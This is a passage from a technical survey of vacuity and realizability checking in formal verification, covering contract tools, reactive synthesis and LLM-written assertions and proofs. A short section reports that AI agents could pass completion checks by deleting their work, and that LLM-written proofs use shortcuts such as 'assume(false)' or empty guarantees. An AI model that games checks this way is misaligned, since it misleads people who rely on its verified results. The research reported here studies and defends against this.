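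Going back to the definition and trying other replacements doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the brake is the only variable in the model and is always on. Any formula about this model is either always true or always false, so every replacement passes and the property counts as vacuous. Now add a blinking hazard light that has no connection to the brake. "The light is on" can now be used as a replacement, and "if the light is on now, it is on at the next step" is false, so the property no longer counts as vacuous, although nothing about the brake has changed.

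Armoni and colleagues noticed this sensitivity in 2003. In their definition, trace vacuity, the replacement is an imaginary signal that may switch on and off in any pattern, even one that nothing in the model follows. The brake property then counts as non-vacuous with or without the light. Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity has a similar weakness in branching-time logics, which can also express that some run exists, and they repaired the definition again. Detecting vacuity under their definition can take exponential time in general, but for properties that concern only what happens on all runs, like those in this section, checking for a vacuous pass reduces to ordinary model checking.

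### Properties that are vacuous in every system

All these checks need a model of the system, but engineers who design with contracts write the contracts first, when there may be no component to model. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues therefore asked when a specification is vacuous regardless of the system.

Inherent vacuity has two definitions. Under the first, a specification is inherently vacuous if replacing one particular subformula with an arbitrary signal gives an equivalent specification. For example, "if the road is wet, the car eventually stops, and if the road is not wet, the car eventually stops" reduces to "the car eventually stops", because the road's condition is irrelevant. Under the second, a specification is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. This definition looks weaker because the irrelevant part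 could differ from one system to the next.

Fisman and colleagues proved that the two definitions agree. Suppose no part of the specification is irrelevant in every system that satisfies it. Then for each part, there is a system that satisfies the specification and in which that part matters. Together, these systems form one large system that can start in any of them, and it also satisfies the specification. If it did so vacuously, some part would be irrelevant throughout, including in the system chosen because that part matters there, which is a contradiction.

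A specification that contradicts itself is an extreme case of inherent vacuity, in which the replaceable part is the entire formula. The check for inherent vacuity therefore also covers the contradictions of the previous section, as long as the engineer can write the specification in this logic. In the worst case, it needs the same order of memory as the simpler consistency check. For components that must respond to inputs, it needs the same order of time as the simpler realizability check.

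### Which reports engineers act on

As the definitions became broader, tools reported more vacuous passes that nobody needed to fix. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) objected that some definitions require slow algorithms, and that published studies show engineers don't regard every detected vacuity as a problem.

Temporal antecedent failure is a narrower notion of vacuity that extends Beatty and Bryant's idea to triggers that unfold over time. Take the rule "if p falls to 40 m and another car then closes in from behind, the warning lights flash". In a model without other traffic, p does fall to 40 m, but the full sequence never occurs, so the rule passes vacuously. The method for detecting such failures adds negligible time because it uses the automaton that the model checker already builds for the property. It also explains why the property was vacuous.

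On the braking property, a check based on this notion separates the two reports in the table. It flags the model with the 50 m mistake, where the trigger never occurs, and omits the harmless report about the correct model. Ben-David and colleagues write that, in their experience, such a failure always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. Beer and colleagues said the same of vacuous passes in 1997, also from experience and with a narrow check. The narrower check can miss errors, however. The triggers in the multiplier did occur, so a check limited to triggers would not have led Purandare and Somenzi to the overflow error.

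A sensible order would be to check triggers on every run, then replace every part of the property once the obvious mistakes are fixed and someone has time to read the reports.

### An assumption that holds only in the model

Suppose the camera model is correct, p is within 5 m of the true distance, and the model checker prints a witness. In this witness, p reaches 40 m when the obstacle is 43 m away, the controller brakes, and the car stops 9.7 m short of the obstacle. The trigger occurs, so the property is not vacuous.

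No vacuity check could have predicted the collision on the rainy evening described earlier. The check changes the property and compares the results on the same model, and that model doesn't include the network's 9 m error. The witness is also a run of the model, so it shows that the assumption can hold, but not that it holds in the rain.

Vacuity checking can miss even a gap inside the model, depending on how the engineer words the property. In the emergency-braking model of Narter and colleagues, the combined assumption implied that the car never gets within 20 m of a stationary obstacle. A rule about obstacles closer than 15 m would still pass a vacuity check, because another vehicle can cut in at 12 m and trigger the rule. The check would report a problem only if the rule mentioned stationary obstacles.

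### Hardware properties written by language models

Language models now write many of the properties that engineers used to write by hand, which can cause vacuity in a new way. For hardware, these properties are called assertions, and a model typically writes them from an English description of the chip. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) warns that the model may invent a signal that the design doesn't contain. If an assertion's trigger depends on that signal, the trigger may never occur, and the proof tool then accepts the assertion within a few clock cycles.

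Many developers of such systems did not check for vacuity. In *LASA*, Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) compared 11 earlier systems and benchmarks and listed none as checking for it. LASA itself uses a language model, guided by nine theorems from the literature, to remove vacuous properties. This is weaker than running the check, and one of the theorems as printed is too general. It treats a subformula as irrelevant exactly when replacing it with "true" and with "false" gives the same result, but does not require that the subformula occur only once, so the brake property above is a counterexample.

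*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) also identifies vacuous passes as a threat and adds a step that assesses whether an assertion is meaningful. *AssertCoder* (2025) filters assertions by planting faults in the design. It checks every assertion against every faulty version, counts how many faults each assertion detects, and deletes those that detect none. It then gives the language model descriptions of the undetected faults, and the model writes new assertions for them.

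This filter removes many vacuous assertions, because an assertion whose trigger never occurs usually detects no faults. But if the planted faults were all in the controller, the filter would also delete the braking property in the model with the 50 m mistake. That property is fine and the camera model is wrong, so deleting the property automatically would also remove the warning about the camera model.

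The result also depends on which faults the developers plant. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, studied the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They borrowed the term "vacuity" for a check that passes when the thing it should examine is missing, so that an agent could pass by deleting its work. They found 47 defective checks in their own catalogue, in code that had already passed review and shipped. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but they accepted 23.3% of results damaged in new ways.

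An assertion can also be wrong without being vacuous. In *SpecAlign* (2026), the commercial proof tool JasperGold proved 46 machine-written assertions that SpecAlign labels as contradicting the written specification. A proof tool checks an assertion against the design, so an assertion that contradicts the specification will pass if the design contradicts it in the same way.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

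Language models also write software together with its proof. In the language Dafny, a programmer can attach "requires" clauses to code, which correspond to the assumption A, and "ensures" clauses, which correspond to the guarantee G. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a published system of this kind with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no "ensures" clause at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a specification.

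A contract without an "ensures" clause permits any result. Dafny had still proved other properties of these programs, such as termination. The system's prompt contained an example without an "ensures" clause, and the researchers think the language model may have followed it. The example did state expected results for particular inputs, but Dafny assumes such statements are true during the proof and tests them only when the program runs.

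Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a 98% rate of vacuity, because their check looks only for a reference to a named definition. It rejects a meaningful clause written out in full and accepts a reference to a definition that is always true. For a program that should return the largest number in a list, a definition that only requires the result to be at least 0 would pass the check, and a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy that definition.

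They also tested their own system, which rejects any component without such a reference. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests. The researchers compared these programs' specifications with the intended ones, checking whether the preconditions were equivalent and whether the postconditions accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs passed the whole evaluation. This result is probably more relevant to a reviewer than the 1.9%, though it mixes assumptions that are too strong with guarantees that are too weak.

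Some vacuous proofs come from shortcuts that a simple text search can find. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models specifications and asked for code with proofs. In the tasks for the Rust verifier Verus, the placeholder for the missing code contains the statement "assume(false)". Keeping this line makes anything provable, for the same reason that Rushby's drift axiom did. The researchers therefore searched each answer for known shortcuts before counting it as a success. They also used a language model to catch translated specifications that had lost their content, for example where "ensures true" had replaced a real requirement. When they inspected a random sample by hand, they still found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions, some because the translation was poor and others because the original human-written specification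 was incomplete.

### The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem

The largest recent project took its specifications from a different source: existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the programs don't crash on any input up to 64 MB.

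It is unclear whether Anthropic and Theorem also checked these specifications for vacuity. The method avoids one danger, because the language model doesn't write the specification and so can't invent a trigger for it. OpenNET reports that the work also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat. A specification that every program satisfies could not have exposed them. This is less reassuring for the libraries where the proof succeeded at the first attempt than for those where Claude found errors.

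A converted fuzz test can still be vacuous. Many fuzz tests begin by discarding inputs that are too short or have the wrong format. If a mistake made one of them discard every input, the program would always exit normally, and the proof would be easy even though the library's code never ran. An engineer could rule this out by finding one input that reaches the library. The record of past runs may already contain one if the fuzz test is in regular use.

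The proofs also depend on assumptions about the machine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantees as limited to particular starting points in the libraries and to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A vacuity check could show that a library's code runs inside this model. Engineers would have to test a real processor running Linux to find out whether it behaves like the model.

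## Why is a consistent contract not enough, and what does a realizability check add?

Gacek and colleagues used an assignment in a graduate software architecture course as a feasibility test for AGREE. Six teams of four students each specified the control software of a simplified microwave oven. The software had one part for the heating element and one for the display panel. Each team turned a list of English requirements into contracts for both parts, then used the contracts to prove three safety requirements of the whole oven. All six teams completed the proofs, but the researchers report that only one team had written contracts that anyone could implement.

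One of the other teams started from two sensible requirements for the display. The number of seconds left shall decrease while the oven is cooking, and it shall not change while the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a button. The team wrote them as two guarantees, in which a prime marks the value at the next time step:

cooking′ ⇒ seconds′ ≤ seconds − 1

(keypad enabled ∧ no digit pressed) ⇒ seconds′ = seconds

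Suppose the oven is cooking with 30 seconds left, the keypad is enabled and nobody touches it. The first guarantee requires the display to show at most 29 at the next step, and the second requires exactly 30, so no display controller can satisfy both.

The system proof still succeeded because AGREE uses the components' guarantees as premises. It checks only behaviours that satisfy all of them, and none do while the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled and untouched. Any safety requirement about that situation therefore passes, even one requiring the oven to heat with its door open.

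### Some inputs or every input

AGREE already had a consistency check, but it did not catch the error. The check is a satisfiability test on the guarantees, so a single behaviour that satisfies them all, such as that of an idle oven, is enough to pass. Passing shows that the component can work in some environment, but it has to work in every environment its assumptions allow.

A smaller contract makes the difference easy to see. It comes from Katis, Gacek and Whalen (2015), in *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms*. A component receives an integer "in" and produces an integer "out". It makes no assumptions and has two guarantees:

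out = 2·in and out ≥ 0.

If `in` is 3, then `out` can be 6, so the contract is consistent. If `in` is −3, `out` would have to be −6 and also at least 0. The component must accept this input, so no implementation can satisfy the contract. This conflict is easy to spot in a two-line contract, but Katis and colleagues point out that real contracts can have dozens or hundreds of assumptions and guarantees.

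Realizability is stricter than the receptiveness condition of Yu and colleagues. Receptiveness also covers every allowed input, but it is defined over complete behaviours, in which all the inputs are known. A real component has to respond at each step without knowing later inputs. For example, a contract could require a warning light to come on one second before another car cuts in. This contract is receptive, because a correct pattern for the light exists for every complete record of the traffic, but it is unrealizable, because the component would have to predict the traffic.

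### Four conditions on a component

Gacek and colleagues model a component as a transition system. It has a set I of states in which it may start, and a relation T that specifies which states may follow the current one after a given input. A state includes the component's memory and its outputs. The contract has an assumption A about the inputs, a guarantee G_I about the initial state and a guarantee G_T about each step. A transition system realizes the contract if it meets four conditions:

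1. Every initial state satisfies G_I.
2. In every state that the component can reach under allowed inputs, each step it takes in response to an allowed input satisfies G_T.
3. There is at least one initial state.
4. In every state that the component can reach under allowed inputs, it has a next step for each allowed input.

A component with no behaviour meets the first two conditions, just as it meets M ∩ A ⊆ G, but the third and fourth rule it out. The contract is realizable if at least one transition system meets all four.

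A tool can't try every possible transition system, so the researchers found an equivalent condition that mentions only the contract. They call a state viable if the component can keep responding from there forever:

Viable(s) = for every input i allowed by A, there is a next state s′ that G_T permits and that is also viable.

A contract is realizable exactly when some state that satisfies G_I is viable. If a working component exists, its initial state is viable. Conversely, if a viable initial state exists, a component can start there and always move to another viable state.

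The state s′ must also be viable because a violation can become unavoidable well before it happens. For example, a contract for the whole braking car might require only that the distance d stay above 0, with time advancing in steps of one second. The car is 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 6 m/s². Full braking leaves 13 m after one second and 2 m after two. The car is then still moving at 8 m/s and needs 5.3 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle during the third second. It had a permitted response for two steps, but the state at 30 m was not viable. At 100 m and the same speed, the state is viable.

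### The base check and the extend check

No tool can test an endless chain of responses directly, so the algorithm of Gacek and colleagues runs two checks for each number of steps n, starting at 0.

The base check looks for an initial state from which the component can respond to all allowed inputs for at least n steps. If there is none, the contract is unrealizable and the algorithm stops. The extend check tests whether the component can always respond to any allowed input for one more step after any n steps that respect the contract, starting from any state. If it can, the component can respond forever from the initial state found by the base check, so the contract is realizable. If the extend check fails, the algorithm adds 1 to n and repeats both checks.

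For the doubling contract, the base check passes at n = 0 because no response is needed yet, but the extend check fails because no state has a valid response to −3. At n = 1 the base check fails for the same reason, and the algorithm reports that the contract is unrealizable. If the contract also assumes that `in` is at least 0, the extend check passes at n = 0, and a component that doubles its input realizes the contract.

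The base check requires that for every first input there is a response such that for every second input there is a response, and so on. A formula for n steps switches between "for every" and "there is" 2n times, so even small cases were too hard for the solvers of the time. The researchers replaced it with a simplified base check, which requires that every permitted path of n steps from an initial state can be extended by one more step. Solvers handle this much better. When the check fails, it produces a concrete run in which the component obeys the contract for n steps and then cannot continue without breaking it.

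### Why the algorithm can reject a good contract or never finish

The simplified check is too strict because it requires every permitted path to continue, while a component needs only one good path. In the braking car example, the contract requires d to stay above 0, so the car may coast from 100 m to 20 m. If it then brakes fully, it has 3 m left after one second, is still moving at 14 m/s, and has no permitted next step. The simplified check would therefore reject the contract, even though a controller that brakes at 40 m satisfies it.

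Gacek and colleagues knew about this weakness but considered such false rejections unlikely in practice. They had met none in their case studies and thought engineers could almost always rewrite a wrongly rejected contract. For the car, the rewritten contract could also guarantee that d always exceeds the stopping distance v²/12, where v is the speed. If this is true now, full braking keeps it true at the next step, so no permitted path gets stuck and both checks pass at n = 1.

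The algorithm with the original base check doesn't reject realizable contracts, but it can run forever. One example is a contract over the integers whose only requirement is that a step may not start from state 0. A component that starts in state 1 and stays there realizes this contract. But permitted paths of any length can end at 0, so the extend check fails for every n while the base check keeps passing.

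An unrealizable contract can have the same effect. Suppose the state starts at any whole number from 0 up, must fall by 1 at each step and can't go below 0. Every component eventually gets stuck at 0. Yet for any n there is an initial state that allows n steps, namely n itself, so the base check never fails. The simplified check rejects this contract because a component that starts at 0 has no next step.

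No algorithm can decide realizability for all contracts over unbounded numbers, so the JRealizability tool stops at a time limit or, by default, after 200 steps. It then reports how far the base check got.

### Faults in a flight control system and an infusion pump

Gacek and colleagues ran the tool on the flight control system with four computers, on a medical infusion pump and on the students' microwaves.

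| Contracts | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control system as a whole | realizable | 1.76 s |
| Flight control computer | unrealizable | 0.98 s |
| Pump: infusion manager | unrealizable | 0.20 s |
| Pump: five other contracts | all realizable | 0.10 to 0.32 s each |
| Microwave: six heating controllers | five realizable, one unrealizable | 0.10 to 0.23 s each |
| Microwave: six display controllers | four unrealizable, two unknown | 0.20 to 0.52 s each; the unknowns reached the limit of 1,000 s |

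The researchers confirmed every "unrealizable" result by hand, and they had an implementation for every contract that the tool called realizable.

The fault in the flight control computer concerned a gain, the factor by which a computer multiplies its command to an actuator. One requirement set the gain to 1 if the computer's data link to the other computers had failed. Another set it to 0 if the link indicated that the component computing the gain was faulty. If both conditions held, the requirements conflicted, because the gain cannot be both 1 and 0. The engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalized them all missed this. Backes and colleagues describe a closely related conflict in the same system, between a gain of 1 for a failed link and a gain of 0 for an actuator command that the system has permanently marked as failed.

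The infusion pump delivers painkillers. In the first two of its nine modes, the commanded flow rate must be 0. Under the English requirement, the flow must never exceed a set rate called "Keep Vein Open" when the alarm detects a severe hazard. The formal guarantee instead required the flow to equal that rate. If a hazard occurs in one of the first two modes and the set rate is above 0, the infusion manager has to command two different flow rates at once. If the guarantee had used "at most" instead of "equal to", a flow of 0 would have satisfied both constraints. AGREE's consistency check had not found this error either.

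The microwave results don't fully match the written account of the course. According to the text, one team wrote implementable requirements, but the table shows no team with two realizable contracts. Four teams had an unrealizable display controller, and the tool timed out on those of the other two, teams 2 and 6. The text also describes a counterexample for team 6. If that counterexample reflects a genuine conflict, team 2 must be the successful team, although the tool never confirmed it. Either way, at least four of the six teams proved the safety of an oven that nobody could build to their contracts.

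Results from six student teams don't show how often professionals make this mistake. The two industrial systems are better evidence that professionals make it at all, and earlier analysis had missed their faults. Katis and colleagues add that the most critical systems in the study already had implementations that were supposed to work. The discoveries in those systems forced a complete revision of the formal requirements.

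Gacek and colleagues also observed that engineers trying to complete a proof can change component requirements until nobody can implement them. When a system proof fails, the tool prints a counterexample, and one way to remove it is to strengthen a component's guarantees. Each stronger guarantee makes the system proof easier but the component harder to build. Adding a guarantee that contradicts another one for the inputs in the counterexample also removes it. Without a realizability check, the engineer sees only that the proof now succeeds.

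### When an extra assumption is the repair

An engineer can repair an unrealizable contract by weakening a guarantee or by adding an assumption that excludes the troublesome inputs. Adding an assumption is often less work because the guarantees and the system proof that uses them can stay as they are, but someone must then discharge the new assumption.

In team 6's contract, the seconds had to decrease by one at each step of cooking, and had to be 0 when the keypad became enabled with no digit pressed. If both requirements applied with 30 seconds left, the display would have to show 29 and 0 at once. Gacek and colleagues concluded that the contract lacked the assumption that the keypad is disabled during cooking. This assumption is harmless if the heating controller guarantees it, but if the oven lets people add time during cooking, the assumption is false and the repaired contract does not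 constrain what the display does.

The proposed repair for the flight control computer, which is to assume that a failed link never declares the component faulty, is more doubtful. It relies on a broken part to behave correctly in one respect, but broken parts can behave in almost any way, as with the clocks that show different times to different computers. Backes and colleagues took their related conflict to the people who had written the requirements, who chose an order of precedence instead. A command marked as failed always gets a gain of 0, and the rule that a failed link sets the gain to 1 applies only to commands that are not marked as failed. This repair adds no assumption, so it also works when both failures occur together.

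The emergency-braking model of Narter and colleagues contains an assumption of this kind in its target contract, which says what the supervisor and the vehicle must achieve together. The target limits the speed according to the distance d to the obstacle. To respect the limit, the supervisor may command at most d − 1.5 m/s, because the vehicle can exceed a command by 0.5 m/s. The vehicle accepts only commands of at least 0, but at a distance of 1 m the supervisor would have to command −0.5 m/s or less. The target contract avoids the problem by assuming that d is never below 1.5 m, which is a strong assumption about the traffic for a system meant to prevent collisions.

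If no input satisfies an assumption, the component never has to respond to anything, so the contract is realizable as long as some initial state satisfies G_I. A realizability check therefore can't replace a consistency check on the assumptions, and neither check shows whether the assumptions are true. Katis (2020) warns in *Formal Techniques for Realizability Checking and Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems* that engineers should describe the environment as carefully as the system. Too few or too many constraints on the environment can lead to undesirable behaviour even if an implementation exists.

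### A soundness proof with a vacuous part

Engineers who trust a realizability check also rely on the argument that its algorithm is correct. Katis and colleagues formalized that argument in the proof assistant Coq and found several mistakes in their handwritten version. One theorem was missing the premise that at least one initial state exists. Their definition of a reachable state also left out the initial states. Under that definition, no state is reachable, because every reachable state must follow another reachable one. The second and fourth conditions for a realization would therefore hold for any component. The researchers report that these mistakes did not affect the tool.

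The published Coq code contains another mistake. The extend check should concern one contract, with a particular assumption A and guarantee G_T. The paper, and later the thesis of Katis, define it for a number of steps n as

∀ s A G_T, extendable n s A G_T.

The ∀ in this definition ranges over every assumption and every guarantee as well as every state. No n can satisfy the definition, because it covers the contract that counts down to 0, which for any n has a path that gets stuck after n steps. Under the theorem about "realizable" answers, a contract is realizable if it passes both checks. As printed, the theorem is vacuous because its premise is always false.

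Coq accepted the theorem anyway. The handwritten argument for the algorithm uses the correct definition, so the mistake is no reason to distrust the tool's results. Deleting "A G_T" after the ∀ fixes it. The theorem about "unrealizable" answers doesn't use the extend check, so this mistake doesn't make it vacuous. Trying to apply the faulty theorem to one realizable contract would have exposed the problem. Pike recommended essentially the same test for axioms.

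### Checking a large specification in parts

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, which it translates into logic. In *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Mavridou, Katis and colleagues added realizability checking and a way to split large specifications to FRET.

One method splits a specification into groups that can be checked separately. It links two requirements if they mention a common output or internal variable, and it puts requirements with no chain of links between them in separate groups. A proof shows that, if the assumption concerns only inputs and every group keeps the whole assumption, the specification is realizable exactly when each group is. Every group needs the whole assumption because a group with only part of it might fail on an input that the specification never has to handle.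 For example, if one group assumes only that an input is above 0 and another assumes only that it is below 3, the first group might fail on an input of 5, which the whole assumption rules out.

Splitting also helps to locate a fault. A specification for a liquid mixer had 12 requirements in six groups, only one of which was unrealizable. In that group, one requirement opens a valve when someone presses the start button while the liquid is low, and another closes the same valve when someone presses the emergency button. Nothing specifies what happens if someone presses both buttons at once. An assumption that this never happens would make the group realizable, but it could fail in the kind of panic the emergency button is meant for. Giving the emergency button priority would be a better repair.

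Mavridou and colleagues used two algorithms, JSyn and JSyn-vg. JSyn is based on the simplified checks described above. Katis developed JSyn-vg to overcome the false rejections. It computes the set of viable states by repeatedly discarding states from which the component could get stuck. Its unrealizable verdicts are more reliable than JSyn's, but it is often much slower. Splitting the contract reduced JSyn-vg's time on an abstract autopilot from 1,525 seconds to less than 7. On the flight control computer's contract, JSyn-vg had produced no result within 12 hours. After the researchers broke the nine long requirements into 79 short ones, which formed 38 groups, it found the contract realizable in 16 seconds.

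The component that computes the gain had a separate contract, which was unrealizable. When the researchers split it into groups, they were surprised to find that one group contained only one "guarantee", which mentioned only inputs. Yu and colleagues' supplier has the same mistake in its guarantee that x is below 1.

The results also include a false rejection of the kind that Gacek and colleagues had considered unlikely. In one of a set of flight-control problems from Lockheed Martin, JSyn rejected the contract of a monitor for three redundant signals after 3.3 seconds. JSyn-vg found the same contract realizable after 243 seconds. An engineer who believed the first result might have added an unnecessary assumption to the contract. Mavridou and colleagues recommend relying on JSyn's "realizable" results and using JSyn-vg to establish that a contract is unrealizable.

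For three of the six Lockheed Martin problems in the results, neither algorithm could settle the whole specification. One of these specifications was for a neural network that makes predictions. It had only four requirements, but they were all linked, so splitting didn't help. Non-linear arithmetic, such as products of variables, caused trouble in several cases. The repaired contract for the braking car might have the same problem because it contains v².

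### The tools in 2025 and 2026

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes FRET as free, open-source and under active development. The tool can translate requirements into contracts for the model checker Kind 2 and into runtime monitors. Some contract tools focus on checks other than realizability. In the overview by Narter and colleagues, for example, OCRA checks whether the contracts of the parts together refine the contract of the whole.

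Formalizing requirements before the check can take a lot of work. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalized 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. This took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, and produced 117 different formal requirements. The expert had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9.

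The realizability analysis then revealed conflicts and underspecified requirements, and some of the checks timed out. The analysis also dropped the probabilities, so for the collision requirement it did not address whether a sensor can detect 90% of potential collisions.

Chakraborty and colleagues also require the robot to stop immediately when it loses track of the user. In the formal version, the robot must make the variable "motion stopped" true at once. This requirement is realizable on its own, because a component can set the variable to true. A moving arm needs time to slow down, but the check can't account for this unless the contract describes the arm's motion.

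The same limitation affects the perception contract of the braking car, which guarantees that the reported distance p is within b metres of the true distance d. If the engineer enters d as an input, a component that copies d to p realizes the contract even for b = 0. The real network receives camera images and has to estimate d from them. A realizability check would accept both b = 0 and b = 5, so engineers have to examine the network itself to find out which bounds it can meet.

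## Can a component satisfy its contract by making its own assumptions fail?

In the braking example, hard braking tilts the camera, so the controller makes one of its own assumptions false by accident. A program that constructs controllers can produce this kind of failure routinely, because it accepts any controller that satisfies the implication A ⇒ G, and making A false is sometimes the easiest way to satisfy it.

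### Building a controller from its specification

A realizability check determines whether a suitable component exists, and reactive synthesis also builds one. An engineer writes the assumptions and guarantees, and a program computes a controller that responds correctly to every input the assumptions allow.

The engineer then has to get the specification right instead of the controller. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, consider this harder than specifying an existing system, because there is no system to compare the specification with. Maoz and Ringert (2019), in *Spectra*, describe a Lego forklift whose synthesised controller destroyed the lifting mechanism by issuing a lift command when the cargo was already lifted. The specification had not forbidden this, so they added a guarantee that the forklift never lifts when loaded and never drops when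 empty.

Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Engineers therefore often use a restricted form, generalized reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), which takes only singly exponential time. Narter and colleagues write their contracts in GR(1), which allows three kinds of assumptions and the same three kinds of guarantees. The table shows them for a robot that patrols two rooms with a door between them, an example adapted from *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015).

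| Kind | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: holds at the start | the door is closed | the robot is in the inner room |
| Safety: holds at every step | the door never opens while the robot stands just inside it | the robot never drives into a closed door |
| Recurring: holds infinitely often | the door is open | the robot is in the inner room; the robot is in the outer room |

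The synthesis program treats the specification as a game. At each step, the environment chooses the inputs and then the controller chooses the outputs. A player with no permitted move loses. If the game goes on forever, the controller wins when every recurring guarantee holds infinitely often or some recurring assumption holds only finitely often.

The robot can therefore win by driving up to the closed door and staying there. The safety assumption keeps the door closed while the robot is there, but the recurring assumption requires the door to open again. Both assumptions cannot hold if the robot stays, so it satisfies its specification without ever patrolling. They can both hold if the robot moves away, so a satisfiability query does not detect the problem.

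### A robot that parks in the way

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a synthesis tool producing this behaviour in a maze of six cells in two rows. Walls separate the rows on the left and right, so the only way between them is through the middle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | robot's goal | free | obstacle's goal |
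| Lower row | obstacle's goal; obstacle starts here | free | robot's goal; robot starts here |

A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze, and each can move at most one cell at a time, into an unoccupied cell. The robot must visit both of its goals infinitely often, which it could not do if the obstacle stopped permanently in the middle. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle is another robot, which visits its own two goals infinitely often.

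In one sensible strategy, the robot waits in the lower right until the obstacle has gone up, then moves to the lower middle and waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right. The robot then goes up and left to its goal. The return trip works the same way, and both the robot and the obstacle keep visiting their goals forever.

The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. If the obstacle moves up through the middle, the robot drives to the lower left and stays there, so the obstacle can never return to that goal. If the obstacle doesn't start moving immediately, the robot parks in the lower middle and traps the obstacle in its corner. In both cases the robot stops visiting its own goals, but the implication still holds because the assumption about the obstacle is false.

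The synthesised robot is a vacuous implementation. Neither a consistency check nor a realizability check would detect this, because the assumptions are consistent and the specification is realizable, as the sensible strategy shows.

A vacuity check on the finished controller would catch this strategy. The check replaces the guarantees with "false", which gives the property "the assumptions never all hold", and this is true on every run of the parked robot. But a controller that blocks its environment only in some situations can pass the check, because a single run that satisfies the assumptions makes the new property fail.

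Ehlers and colleagues give an example of such selective blocking on a larger grid of 15 by 8 cells. The robot patrols between two places and may assume that an obstacle next to it eventually moves away. When the obstacle is in the lower left corner, the robot drives to its goal if it is already nearby. If the goal is farther away, the robot may instead drive to the corner and trap the obstacle there.

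### The check for well-separation

A specification is well-separated if the system cannot force its environment to break the assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed a check for this property that reuses the ordinary synthesis algorithm:

1. Keep all the assumptions about the environment.
2. Remove the system's initial and safety guarantees, so that it may do anything.
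3. Replace its recurring guarantees with "false", a goal that it can never reach.
4. Solve the game. If the system can still win from some state the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated.

The third step makes the result easy to interpret because a system with an impossible goal can win only if the environment breaks an assumption. In the maze, the robot still wins by parking, so the specification fails the check. The tool can also compute both a strategy that forces the violation and a minimal set of assumptions responsible for it.

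The check also applies to the braking car if the model includes the suspension. Suppose one safety assumption is that full braking tilts the camera at the next step, and another is that the camera is always level. After full braking, the environment has no permitted move and loses, which the check detects before anyone drives the car.

One repair is to add a guarantee that the controller never brakes harder than 4 m/s², if that is gentle enough to keep the camera level. Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 50 m instead of 33.3 m, so the controller has to start braking at 56.7 m to keep the 6.7 m margin. The controller can no longer tilt the camera, but the specification still fails the check, because the check's second step removes the new guarantee.

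*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) reports a false alarm of this kind with a simulated delivery robot. The specification assumed that the robot never carries two items, and a separate guarantee forbade it to grab anything while carrying something. Without that guarantee, the check found a state in which the robot had picked up two items, so the assumption was already false and no later input could make it true again.

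The researchers reworded the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one, so the environment can avoid the problem by letting the second grab fail. This removed the alarm in all seven specifications they tested. Five became well-separated, and the other two also had a real defect. The synthesised strategies did not change for any of the seven, so the alarm was unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

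Maoz and Ringert ran their check on 79 specifications and concluded that non-well-separation is "a common problem". Because of false alarms like the one above, the number of specifications that fail the check is an upper limit on the number that produce a bad controller, and it can be much higher. Conner and colleagues report both numbers for a smaller and less varied set of specifications.

### Stricter semantics

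An engineer can try to repair the assumptions by hand, for example by allowing the door to stay closed while the robot stands inside it. Ehlers and colleagues object that such exceptions can be numerous and hard to find. Researchers have therefore changed the synthesis objective.

One change is to use a stricter implication. Under the plain implication, a robot taxi could run red lights all morning as long as it blocked a junction forever in the afternoon. The broken assumption would excuse everything, including what happened before it broke. Maoz and Ringert give the strict version as a formula:

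(θᵉ → θˢ) ∧ (θᵉ → G(Hρᵉ → ρˢ)) ∧ ((θᵉ ∧ Gρᵉ) → (all GF Jᵉ → all GF Jˢ)).

Here θ stands for the initial conditions, ρ for the safety conditions and J for the recurring conditions, while e stands for the environment and s for the system. G means "at every moment", H means "at every moment so far", and GF means "infinitely often". The middle part requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions, so the taxi may no longer run red lights.

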